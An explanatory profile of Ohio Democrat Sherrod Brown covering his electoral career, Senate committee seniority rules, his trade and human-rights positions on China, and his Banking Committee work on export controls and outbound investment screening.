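# Sherrod Brown: Ohio Politics, Senate Career and Banking Committee Chairmanship

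## From the Ohio legislature to the US Senate, 1975–2019

Sherrod Brown is a Democratic politician from Ohio who sat in the US Senate from 2007 to 2025, lost re-election in 2024, and won the state's other seat in a special election on 3 November 2026. As of 6 December 2026, he is senator-elect. Jon Husted, the Republican he beat, serves until 15 December under state law (Marietta Times, *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). Brown told supporters in *Answering your questions* (2026) that if the Senate adjourns before 15 December, he will have to wait until 3 January to take office.

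Brown held elected office for 48 of the 50 years between January 1975 and January 2025. A local Democratic leader recruited him to run for the Ohio House during his final year at Yale, where he graduated in 1974 with a degree in Russian studies. He won in November 1974 at age 21, the youngest person elected to the chamber up to that time. The Biographical Directory of Congress dates his service there from 1975 to 1982. While a legislator, he earned master's degrees in education and public administration at Ohio State University and taught for two years at its Mansfield campus.

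In 1982 he ran for Ohio secretary of state, the official who oversees the state's elections. He won a four-way Democratic primary against rivals including Dennis Kucinich, a former mayor of Cleveland, and then beat the Republican Virgil Brown. He took office in January 1983 and concentrated on voter registration, having his staff seek out unregistered Ohioans. He won a second term in 1986, beating Vincent Campanella. His only general-election defeat before 2024 came in 1990, when he lost a heated campaign to Bob Taft, a Republican who later became governor.

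### The US House, 1993–2007

Brown got a chance to return to elected office in 1992, when Don Pease, the Democrat who had held Ohio's 13th Congressional District for eight terms, retired. Brown moved from Mansfield to Lorain to run for the seat, which covered suburbs west and south of Cleveland. The Democratic primary was harder than the general election. The district leaned Democratic, and in November he easily beat Margaret Mueller, a little-known Republican. Voters re-elected him six times.

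Two of his House committees dealt with issues related to technology and China. He became the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee and also sat on its subcommittees for telecommunications and the internet and for commerce, trade and consumer protection. He was also a member of the International Relations Committee's subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific. These seats let him question officials and offer amendments on communications law and US policy in Asia, but not set either committee's agenda. Republicans won the House in 1994, at the end of his first term, and kept it until he left, so he was in the minority for twelve of his fourteen years there.

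Brown's work on tuberculosis is the best example of what he could still get done in the minority. As ranking member of the health subcommittee (its senior minority-party member), he pressed for more federal money to fight the disease, and Congress provided it. Spending is easier for a minority member to influence because Congress has to pass appropriations every year, whichever party is in charge. To get a larger sum for one programme, he needs to persuade a few colleagues who write those bills, without having to win the majority over to his party's views. A tuberculosis programme also threatens no industry and divides neither party, so this success is a poor guide to how Brown would fare on a subject where the majority's leaders had firm views of their own.

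He mostly lost on those subjects. He opposed permanent normal trade relations with China, which ended Congress's yearly vote on Chinese tariffs, and led the Democratic effort against the Central American trade agreement of 2005. Both measures passed. In April 2006, he joined John Conyers of Michigan and others in suing President George W. Bush and other defendants, alleging that the passage of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 violated the Constitution. The court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

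### Three Senate elections in a state moving right

In August 2005 Brown said he would not challenge Mike DeWine, the two-term Republican incumbent, in the 2006 Senate race. He changed his mind in October, shortly after Paul Hackett, an Iraq War veteran, said he would soon enter the race. Hackett withdrew the following February, and Brown won the primary with 78% of the vote against Merrill Keiser, a trucking business owner.

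DeWine raised $14.9 million to Brown's $8.9 million, but his approval rating was 38%, and in mid-October national Republicans began moving resources to races they thought they could still win. His campaign admitted that it had digitally added smoke to a photograph of the World Trade Center in one advertisement, and several television stations stopped airing another, about Brown's taxes, because state documents contradicted it. Brown won by 56.2% to 43.8%, or almost half a million votes.

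In 2012 Brown ran against Josh Mandel, the 34-year-old state treasurer. Outside groups spent more than $60 million on television advertising for Mandel or against Brown, over five times what groups on the Democratic side spent. Brown won 50.7% to 44.7%, and Scott Rupert, an independent, received 4.6%. In 2018 Brown beat Jim Renacci, a Republican member of the US House, 53.4% to 46.6%.

Brown won by about twelve points in 2006, six in 2012 and seven in 2018. Barack Obama carried Ohio twice, but Donald Trump won it by about eight points in 2016 and by 11.2 points in 2024 (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). County returns show that this shift was already hurting Brown by 2012. Between 2006 and 2012 his share of the statewide vote fell by five and a half points, but it dropped from 46.3% to 33.6% in rural Ashland County and from 61.8% to 51.6%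 in Ashtabula County, on Lake Erie. His share must therefore have held up better elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much of this success was Brown's own. CBS News credited him with a working-class brand that appealed to people who vote for different parties on the same ballot, and described him as the only Democrat in statewide office in Ohio by the time of his 2024 race. The 2018 results support the idea that he had such an appeal, because Ohio reelected him on the same day it elected DeWine, whom he had unseated twelve years earlier, as governor. Timing also helped Brown. He won two of his three Senate races in midterms under a Republican president, when the president's party usually loses ground, and the third when Obama carried Ohio. His 2024 race was his first for the Senate in a year when a Republican carried the state for president, and he lost.

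His politics were well to the left of the state's on most measures. In 1996 he was one of the few House members to vote against the Defense of Marriage Act, and in the *National Journal* rankings for 2011 he tied with eight others as the most liberal member of Congress. He courted voters who disagreed with him on such matters by opposing free trade and constantly emphasizing wages and factory work. David Niven, a University of Cincinnati political scientist whom Stevenson interviewed, thinks economics is the issue on which a Democrat can still compete in Ohio, given its mix of manufacturing, farming and large companies.

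### The vice presidency and the 2020 race

Brown's liberal record and his following in an industrial state twice brought him close to a national campaign. He was among the closest Senate allies of Bernie Sanders of Vermont, but in the 2016 presidential primaries he endorsed Hillary Clinton and campaigned for her in Ohio. He said he had no interest in the vice presidency, but Clinton's campaign vetted him anyway, and the choice of running mate came down to Brown and Tim Kaine of Virginia.

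Clinton chose Kaine. One consideration against Brown was that if he became vice president, Ohio's Republican governor, John Kasich, would appoint his replacement, and Democrats would lose a Senate vote. Virginia's governor, Terry McAuliffe, who would appoint Kaine's replacement, was a Democrat and an ally of Clinton.

After his 2018 victory, Brown began exploring a presidential run in January 2019. In March he announced that he would not run and would stay in the Senate. He was by then the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and became its chair two years later.

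### Chairs, ranking members and seniority

Senators do most of the detailed work on legislation in committees, each covering a field of law, and a senator's influence on a committee depends heavily on their position. The chair, who comes from the majority party, calls hearings and decides which bills and nominations the committee takes up. If the chair ignores a bill, it normally fails without a vote. A chair can block measures much more easily than pass them, because sending a bill to the full Senate takes a majority of the committee, and the majority leader then decides whether it gets time on the floor.

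The ranking member negotiates with the chair, questions witnesses, offers amendments and organises the minority's votes, but does not control the agenda. The ranking member's influence depends on how much the chair needs their help. Most bills need 60 votes to close debate on the Senate floor, so a chair who wants to pass a law often has to make concessions to the ranking member.

The party that controls the Senate holds the committee chairs, and seniority, or length of service, usually determines which senator gets each one. Center Forward's *Congressional Rules Basic DRAFT* (2023), a primer on procedure, describes a tradition in which the longest-serving committee member from the majority becomes chair and the longest-serving from the minority becomes ranking member. The custom has exceptions. The whole Senate formally elects the members of its standing committees, but the parties choose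 them. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments* page lists seniority, expertise and the needs of a senator's state among the factors the parties consider.

Senate Republicans and Democrats choose committee leaders differently. Republicans on each committee elect their leader, subject to a vote of all Republican senators, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). For Democrats, a steering committee under the party leader recommends names for every post, and a majority of all Democratic senators must approve them. Democrats can use that vote to pass over the next senator in line, though Roll Call (2020) still described the top committee posts as generally a matter of seniority.

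Under caucus rules that Democrats have since changed, senior senators who chaired committees also had first choice of the best subcommittees, according to The Intercept (2021). One senator could therefore steer a bill through a committee from start to finish, or chair both the committee that wrote policy in a field and the appropriations subcommittee that funded it. Under the newer rules, a Democrat may take a third chairmanship, counting subcommittees, only after all the others have had the chance to hold two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*.

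Brown's time as the Banking Committee's top Democrat shows how the two conditions combine. He became ranking member in January 2015, when Republicans took over the Senate, and held that post for six years. He became chair in February 2021, after Democrats took control, though his rank among the committee's Democrats had not changed.

| Senate committee | Years | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | 2007–2025 | Chair of the economic policy subcommittee in his first term; ranking member 2015–2021; chair 2021–2025 |
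| Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry | 2007–2025 | Chair of the subcommittee on hunger, nutrition and family farms in his first term; member of the commodities and trade subcommittee 2017–2018 |
| Veterans' Affairs | 2007–2025 | Member |
| Finance | 2013–2025 | Member |
| Appropriations | Early 2010s | Member |
| Select Committee on Ethics | Early 2010s | Member |
| Joint Select Committee on Solvency of Multiemployer Pension Plans | 2018 | Co-chair |

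A biography by the news agency UPI lists the early subcommittee chairmanships, and Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* lists the later agriculture seat. Two of these committees matter most for policy towards China. Finance handles tariffs and trade agreements, and Brown was never its chair or ranking member. Banking, where he spent ten years as chair or ranking member, handles export controls, which require a licence for sending certain goods, software and know-how abroad or forbid it altogether. He did not sit on the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles most communications law, so in the Senate he had little influence over the subject he had followed on the House telecommunications subcommittee.

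Senate Democrats count seniority from a member's most recent entry into their caucus, so a senator who loses and later returns does not automatically regain his old rank. *Sherrod Brown faces a seniority challenge if he tries a comeback* (Everett, 2025) reported this rule while Brown was still deciding whether to run. The rule put Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts ahead of him on the Banking Committee, although she entered the Senate six years after he did. Brown has since asked to chair the Agriculture Committee. Restoring his old rank would require an exception to the caucus's normal rules, and in late November 2026 there was no sign that Democrats planned one, according to KXEL's *Brown, Bennet compete for Senate Agriculture Committee chairmanship* (2026). Precedent is against him, because when Evan Bayh of Indiana tried to return to the Senate in 2016, party leaders said he could not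 move ahead of senators already in line. Everett noted that Brown was one of the senators who stood to benefit.

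## Trade and human-rights work on China

Brown first became involved in China policy in 2000, when Congress took up permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), which would let China keep ordinary tariff rates without a yearly vote. PNTR left those rates unchanged but removed the risk that Congress would raise them the next year, which mattered to companies deciding whether to build factories in China. According to *The China Shock*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the certainty of low trade barriers drew foreign investment to China, but the country's own reforms had already been making its industries more productive.

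The House passed the bill 237–197 on 24 May 2000, with most Democrats opposed, and the Senate passed it 83–15 that September. The yearly vote on China's trade status had been a weak check, since Congress had never used it to withdraw that status. On 18 July, while the bill was still before the Senate, the House voted 281–147 to let China keep the status for another year.

Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, argued for the bill on the House floor. He said that China was a fast-growing market for American chips and computers, and that information technology would help its people learn about the world and push for democratic reform. Brown replied that the Communist Party, the army and Western investors made the decisions about China's economy, and that all three benefited from the existing system and had no reason to change it. The State Department's *Transcript: Lawmakers Clash on China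 Trade Relations* (2000) includes both speeches. Armey was right about the market for chips, but China did not open up politically as he expected.

### From cheap labour to national security

Brown's economic argument starts with wages. He told the House that executives lobbying for PNTR talked about 1.2 billion Chinese consumers but wanted 1.2 billion workers who earned about 30 cents an hour and could not form unions. That July he gave the example of Huffy, a bicycle maker that had closed its last three American plants. Its workers in Celina, Ohio, had earned $17 an hour. According to Brown in *Transcript: Rep. Brown Says PNTR Supporters Seek Workers, Not Trade* (2000), workers in China and other developing countries now made the bicycles for an average of 33 cents an hour.

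Ten years later, Brown traced the effects further in a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record as *China PNTR* (2010). He said that when a big assembly plant leaves Akron or Canton, the small tool-and-die shop that supplied it might lose 30% of its business and cannot follow its customer abroad. Manufacturing skill is lost too, he argued. Americans had developed most wind and solar technology, some of it at a NASA centre 30 miles from his house, but China had gone from making hardly any turbines or panels in 2000 to making close to half the world's supply.

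The last step in Brown's argument is that trade with China strengthened its military. He said in 2000 that China's army owned many of the country's export businesses, and in a 2010 speech that the army had benefited greatly from American trade policy. In an opening statement published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown* (2023), he said the loss of production "helped build up the Chinese military." This is the least supported part of his argument. He gave no estimate of how much export income or industrial skill reached the armed forces, and solar panels, his best example of lost know-how, have little to do with weapons. China also subsidised its exporters, as he complained in the 2010 speech, so the departure of American factories cannot explain all of its success.

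In his book *Myths of Free Trade* (2004), Brown applied the same reasoning to trade policy in general. According to McArdle's *Brown Explores Free Trade in New Book* (2004), he disputed seven supposed myths, including the idea that the war on terror required free-trade agreements. He also argued that when workers are too poor to buy what they make, the world has more goods than customers. He proposed emergency tariffs, protection for "Buy America" laws, and American labour and environmental standards for foreign producers. The Publishers Weekly review, *Myths of Free Trade*, described his case as cogent and full of facts, but "not systematically developed."

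### What happened to Ohio's factory jobs

In the 2023 statement Brown said Ohio had lost more than 276,000 manufacturing jobs since the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and China entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. It is unclear which year his count starts from, but his number is about the right size. Annual figures in FRED's *All Employees* (2025), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, show a net loss of about 316,000 jobs between 1994 and 2023, or 267,000 since 2001.

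It doesn't identify causes, though. Aull (2015), in *Fact check*, found that a similar claim by another Ohio Democrat, Ted Strickland, gave a roughly correct total but misleadingly implied that NAFTA was to blame. The timing fits trade with China better than trade with Mexico. Ohio had more factory jobs in 2000 than in 1994, then lost 250,000 by 2007 and another 151,000 by 2010. There were also two recessions in those years.

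In the best-known research on the China part, three economists compared areas whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with areas that faced less. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to the growth of Chinese competition. The same share in Ohio would be roughly 62,000 jobs, though Ohio may have suffered more than the average state. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimated that the trade deficit with China had displaced 106,400 Ohio jobs through 2013, a figure quoted in the Trump campaign's *Ohio Suffers Under Hillary Clinton Trade Policies*. That estimate covers every industry and is still well under half of Brown's 276,000.

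Automation is the usual alternative explanation. In *The secular decline in US employment over the past two decades*, Abraham and Kearney reviewed more than 150 studies and calculated that Chinese imports displaced about 2.65 million workers across the whole economy between 1999 and 2016, while industrial robots displaced 0.95 million between 2007 and 2016. The periods differ, and the China figure relies on earlier work by Autor's group, so it does not independently test the one-quarter estimate. In the longer *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020), they warn that the causes interact. For example, fewer displaced workers would have left the labour force without disability benefits. In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, Houseman (2018) reviewed the research on factory jobs and found that trade contributed significantly to the losses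 of the 2000s, with little evidence that automation caused them.

Critics think even a quarter is too high. According to *You Autor Know* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, later studies that corrected problems in the original method tended to cut the effect by more than half. The method also compares places with one another, so it shows which did worse but cannot by itself give a national total. Cheap Chinese parts may have saved jobs at American factories that bought them, and without China, imports from Vietnam or elsewhere might have grown instead. Chinese competition probably eliminated tens of thousands of factory jobs in Ohio, but Brown's use of the figure invites listeners to blame trade for the whole loss, which the evidence does not support.

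The evidence better supports Brown's claim about how long the damage lasted. He said in 2023 that families and communities often need a decade or more to recover. Autor and colleagues found that total employment in the hardest-hit areas began to recover after about ten years, but mostly because new people took jobs in shops, restaurants, schools and health care. Few of the original factory workers moved away or changed industry. The same areas became more likely to elect right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats, which made it harder for Brown's party to win in the places he spoke for.

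### CAFTA and the deal with Mexico and Canada

In 2005 Brown spent months as the Democrats' whip against the Central American Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA), working to keep his party together and find Republican allies. He largely succeeded. According to The Nation's *CAFTA Vote Outs "Bush Democrats"*, 187 of the 202 Democrats who voted opposed the agreement, as did 27 Republicans. It still passed, 217–215.

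Republican leaders won the CAFTA vote by using powers that the minority lacked. According to Roll Call's *Vote Held Open, GOP Prevails on CAFTA* (2005), they kept the vote open for about an hour, past midnight, until Robin Hayes of North Carolina switched from no to yes. Two more Republicans, including Steve LaTourette of Ohio, then supplied the last votes. The leaders had also held back a large transport bill so that undecided members could still ask for local projects. Brown called these "middle-of-the-night, sleazy tactics."

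In December 2019, Brown backed the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, President Trump's replacement for NAFTA. It was the first trade agreement he had publicly supported, according to WOSU's *Sen. Sherrod Brown Publicly Backs USMCA For First Time* (2019). Brown had welcomed Trump's promise to renegotiate NAFTA but thought the first draft was no better than earlier agreements. House Democrats, who had the votes to block it, joined unions in holding out for stronger labour rules.

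Brown changed his mind because of an enforcement provision he wrote with Ron Wyden of Oregon. It lets a worker in a Mexican factory report anonymously that the employer is breaking labour law, for instance by blocking a union, and the complaint starts a process with deadlines. If the violation stands, the United States can penalise goods from that factory. Under older agreements, one government generally had to bring a slow case against another. In a speech explaining his vote, printed in the Congressional Record as *United States-Mexico-Canada Trade Agreement* (2020), Brown said the deal was imperfect and that American tax law still rewarded companies for moving abroad by taxing their foreign profits at half the domestic rate. The Senate approved the agreement 89–10 on 16 January 2020, according to *Wyden, Oregon Labor, Ag and Business Leaders Hail Bipartisan Passage* (2020), published by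 Wyden's office.

### The currency bill and the Indo-Pacific framework

Brown's most ambitious China bill dealt with the exchange rate. In the 2000s and early 2010s, many economists thought China was holding down the value of its currency, the yuan, which made its exports cheaper. In late 2011, when a dollar bought about 6.4 yuan, a machine priced at 640 yuan cost an American buyer $100. If the yuan had been worth 25% more, it would have cost $125.

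Brown co-wrote and sponsored the Currency Exchange Rate Oversight Reform Act, which would have let an American industry petition the Commerce Department to treat an undervalued currency as a foreign government's subsidy to its exporters. American law already allowed countervailing duties to offset such subsidies. Commerce would have had to investigate, and if it found a subsidy and the imports were harming the industry, the United States would have imposed a duty. The Senate passed the bill 63–35 in October 2011, but John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, opposed it, and the House never voted on it.

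The Senate passed Brown's bill on undervalued currencies in 2011, before he joined the Finance Committee, after Majority Leader Harry Reid gave it floor time. In 2015, with Brown on the committee, the Senate put a similar provision into a customs bill, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. In 2020, the Commerce Department gave itself the power, by regulation, to impose duties on imports that benefit from an undervalued currency.

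In 2023 Brown helped stop trade negotiations under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, the Biden administration's attempt to build closer economic ties with 13 countries, most of them in Asia and not including China. Brown objected that the framework's trade part lacked enforceable labour standards. He and other Democrats in Congress pressed the administration to drop that part, and in November it abandoned its plan to announce a deal. The administration did not intend to submit the agreement to Congress, so Brown could not threaten to vote against it. His influence came from his standing on trade and from his party's need to hold his seat in 2024. His position also had a drawback, because the administration saw the framework as a way to compete with China for influence in Asia.

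### Human rights and the China commission

The law that Brown voted against in 2000 also created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, partly to make up for the loss of the yearly vote. Vote Smart's *U.S.-China Relations Act of 2000* lists human rights, labour standards and religious freedom among the commission's subjects. Its members come from both chambers of Congress and the executive branch, and Brown chaired it in 2013 and 2014. The commission holds hearings, publishes an annual report and keeps a database of political prisoners. It cannot send bills to the floor or impose sanctions, so Brown could use the chair to draw attention to a case but had to persuade others to act on it.

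In November 2014, weeks after mass protests for free elections began in Hong Kong, Brown and the commission's co-chair, the Republican Chris Smith, introduced the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act with colleagues from both parties. American law treated Hong Kong separately from the rest of China for trade and other purposes. Under the bill, the city could have received new benefits of this kind only if the president found that it was still sufficiently autonomous. The bill died when that Congress ended. A later version, led by the Republican senator Marco Rubio, became law in 2019, after much larger protests.

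Brown had a smaller role on Xinjiang, the western region where China was detaining large numbers of Uyghur Muslims. In a 2018 letter, he and 16 other members of Congress urged the Trump administration to use the Global Magnitsky Act to sanction the officials responsible. The Treasury did so in July 2020. Much more evidence about the camps had come out by then, so it is hard to credit the letter with the decision.

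### Chips and cars

By the time Brown led the Banking Committee, where he worked on export controls and investment screening, Washington had partly come around to his view that the country needed to make more of its own goods. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories, plus a tax credit. The law bars companies that take the subsidies from greatly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Brown voted for it and campaigned for it as a way to bring factories to Ohio.

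In January 2022, before the law passed, Intel announced two chip factories near Columbus that would cost more than $20 billion. It said the pace of the work would depend on federal money, and it postponed a groundbreaking ceremony that summer while Congress argued over the bill. Production was supposed to begin in 2025, but in February of that year Intel delayed it to 2030 or 2031, citing its finances and demand for its chips.

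Brown came closest to seeking a complete ban in his work on Chinese cars. In April 2024 he urged President Biden in a letter to keep Chinese electric vehicles out of the country permanently. He argued that subsidised imports could destroy American carmakers and that internet-connected cars could collect data for the Chinese government. The next month Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric vehicles from 25% to 100%. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule against connected passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology, starting with software in the 2027 model year and hardware in 2030. The rule also stopped Chinese-controlled carmakers from selling connected cars in the United States, including cars built there. This was close to what Brown wanted, though his letter added pressure to an inquiry that Commerce had already opened.

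### Which tariffs Brown supports

Brown has long favoured tariffs on particular goods. In the 2010 speech he praised President Obama for duties on Chinese steel pipe and tyres. He credited the pipe duties with hundreds of jobs in the Mahoning Valley and the tyre duties with 100 new hires at a plant in Findlay. He did not count the higher prices that drillers and motorists paid. In 2016 he called for tariffs on Chinese imports, and in 2018 he backed Trump's tariffs on washing machines. The washing machine tariffs applied to many countries and required no finding of unfair trade, but Whirlpool made washing machines in Clyde, Ohio.

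His language in 2026 was very different. "We need to end this war, we need to end the tariffs," Brown told supporters who asked about his first priorities on 20 November. He said "reckless tariffs" and the war in Iran were crushing Ohio families and farmers by driving up the cost of groceries, diesel and fertiliser. The two positions are consistent if he means Trump's broad tariffs, which raise costs for Ohioans whether or not a foreign producer has broken any rule. Taken literally, though, "end the tariffs" would include the kind of duties he spent two decades seeking, and he made no exception for Chinese steel or cars.

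## The Banking Committee and control of technology exports

Brown had his most direct influence on technology policy during his ten years as the Banking Committee's top Democrat. Banks and housing take up most of the committee's time, but Senate rules also give it jurisdiction over export controls and defence production. Its role in defence production dates from the Korean War, when the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 let the government control prices and credit and steer factories towards military orders. Congress later added the review of foreign investment to the same law. The committee also handles economic sanctions, which work largely through banks.

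Each of these tools applies at a different point in the life of an advanced chip, such as one used to train AI.

| Tool | What it can do in the case of an advanced chip | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The American maker needs a licence to sell the chip to a Chinese buyer, and the government can say no | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department, which decides licences with the Defense, Energy and State departments |
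| Inbound investment review | If a Chinese investor wants to buy the American company that designs the chip, officials can demand changes to the deal and the president can block it | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury |
| Outbound investment screening | An American fund that wants to invest in a Chinese chip designer must notify the government or, in the most sensitive cases, stay out | The Treasury |
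| Defense Production Act | The government can make the manufacturer fill a military order ahead of other customers, or help pay for a new production line | Mainly the Defense Department, with BIS handling some priority orders |
| Economic sanctions | The government can freeze a Chinese chip company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it | The Treasury |

The Banking Committee writes and oversees these laws, but it doesn't decide which chips need a licence, and the Appropriations Committee funds the agencies. The House splits the same subjects between Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls, and Financial Services, which handles CFIUS and the DPA.

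### The two laws of 2018

As ranking member, Brown worked with the Republican chair, Mike Crapo of Idaho, on two laws that Congress passed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Export Control Reform Act gave BIS a permanent legal basis for controlling dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The previous law had lapsed, and presidents had kept the controls in force by renewing an emergency declaration every year. The new law also required the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security, and to control their export.

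The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 widened the range of deals that CFIUS could examine. Previously, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. The law added some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology and some purchases of land near military bases. It also linked export controls to CFIUS reviews, because once BIS lists a technology as emerging, certain foreign investments in companies that make it require a notice to CFIUS. Brown was one of several people behind the law. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, and the Trump administration supported it.

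A year later, Brown doubted that the administration was carrying out the laws properly. At a hearing on 18 July 2019, he said that officials should keep security decisions about exports separate from trade, and that they were failing to do so with ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecommunications companies. Trump had lifted a ban on ZTE's purchases of American parts during trade talks in 2018. In June 2019, Trump promised to allow some sales to Huawei, weeks after BIS restricted them.

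Brown asked Eric Hirschhorn, who had run BIS under President Obama, whether it had the resources it needed. Hirschhorn said no, explaining that the bureau was "one deep", so nobody could fill in if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke a leg. According to the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), he put the budget at around $114 million and thought it should be at least $130 million. The administration had sent nobody to answer questions, and when Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, complained, Brown could only promise to take it up with Crapo.

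Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, told the same hearing that a modern AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power. Export controls can do little about the first two, because companies already guard their data and researchers post new algorithms online. Computing power depends on physical chips, which are easier to control. Buchanan expected useful controls to target chips and probably the machines that make them, with help from allies, since much of the engineering expertise is abroad. BIS took roughly this approach in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

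### What Brown did as chair

A chair has more control over nominations than over most legislation. BIS had not had a full set of confirmed leaders since the 2018 law. By July 2022 the Senate had confirmed Alan Estevez to run it, Thea Kendler to oversee export licensing and Matthew Axelrod to lead enforcement. In a committee statement, Brown thanked Pat Toomey, the senior Republican, for his help. He needed Republican cooperation because each party had 12 seats on the committee. That February, Republicans had stalled President Biden's nominees to the Federal Reserve by staying away from the vote.

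Estevez testified on 14 July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Brown said BIS had issued 12 new rules since the invasion and that exports to Russia from the countries imposing sanctions had fallen by 60%. He asked the bureau to agree on more controls with allies and urged Congress to pass the CHIPS and Science Act that month, which it did.

At a hearing on 31 May 2023, Brown asked witnesses about four proposals from other senators, each with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. The proposals covered American investment abroad, Chinese purchases of farmland, exports of personal data, and foreign communications technology. The hearing gave the sponsors a public case to take to the rest of the Senate.

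In January 2024 Brown asked for stronger legal powers and more money for the agencies, a faster effort to bring other countries into American controls, and better analysis of how those controls affected China and American companies. In his statement, *We Need a China Policy for the World We Live In Today* (Senate Banking Committee, 2024), he complained, citing Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, that BIS's export control budget was about the same as ten years earlier despite a growing workload. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said at the hearing that Commerce needed its own analysts so that it did not have to rely on industry for information, according to Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say*.

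Kendler was more specific about the budget complaint at a hearing on 25 July 2024. She said the budget had barely kept up with inflation over the past decade. Meanwhile, BIS had taken on new controls against both Russia and China. She wanted roughly $100 million to replace old computer systems, but acknowledged that she was not speaking to an appropriations committee. Brown had left Appropriations years earlier, so he could publicise the shortage but had little power to end it. At the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), he asked how a renewed DPA could do more for American manufacturing. He also supported a proposed CFIUS rule on land near military bases, including Wright-Patterson in Ohio.

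### The outbound investment amendment

Export controls could stop an American company from selling a chip to China, but in early 2023 an American fund could still invest in and advise a Chinese company designing its own chips. Cornyn and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had tried in 2021 to let the government review and block such deals. When that failed, they wrote the weaker bill that Brown raised at the May 2023 hearing.

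On 25 July 2023, the Senate voted 91–6 to add Senators Cornyn and Casey's outbound investment amendment to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act. The amendment would have required investors to tell the Treasury about certain deals in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, 14 days before or after the transaction depending on its type. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (2023) lists six fields, including advanced chips, AI and quantum technology. The amendment would not have let the government block or change a deal, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Outbound Transaction Notification Regime* (2023).

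Two weeks later, Biden ordered the Treasury to create a programme of its own. It covered fewer technologies and only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but it would ban some investments as well as require notice of others.

The amendment failed in the House. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of Financial Services, preferred to sanction individual Chinese companies rather than restrict whole industries. Two other Republican chairs, Michael McCaul of Foreign Affairs and Mike Gallagher of the select committee on China, disagreed with him. Speaker Mike Johnson left the amendment out of the final defence bill and told the chairmen to resolve their dispute early in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023). Burack and Beaver (2024), in *Mistake*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, blamed McHenry but noted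 that Johnson could have overruled him. Brown accused House politicians of playing politics. Although he had the support of 91 senators, he could not restore the measure because both chambers must agree on the final text.

The Treasury went ahead without Congress and issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, with effect from 2 January 2025, according to Steptoe's *Treasury finalizes outbound investment regime*. Brown left the Senate on 3 January. The programme still rested on a presidential order that a later president could revoke. After both Brown and Casey had lost their seats, Congress gave it a firmer basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the NDAA that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

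The 2025 law is stronger than the amendment the House rejected because it lets the Treasury ban investments. According to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, it also extends the existing programme to hypersonic systems and supercomputing, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Congress wrote it into the DPA, which the Banking Committee oversees.

The Treasury must issue new rules by 13 March 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act codifies and expands outbound investment rules*. It proposed them on 22 October 2026, with public comments due by 7 December. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the proposed bans as unusually broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The programme has been small so far, with roughly 100 notifications to the Treasury in about 21 months,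 according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 over a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

House leaders dropped two more of Brown's priorities from the 2023 defence bill. One was an amendment by Tester and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, to bar buyers from the same four countries from acquiring American farmland. The Senate had passed it 91–7, according to American Action Forum's *Senate defense bill amendments would increase scrutiny of capital flows*. The CFIUS rule that Brown supported in July 2024 addressed part of the same concern by letting the government review land purchases around 59 more bases, but it did not cover farmland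 elsewhere.

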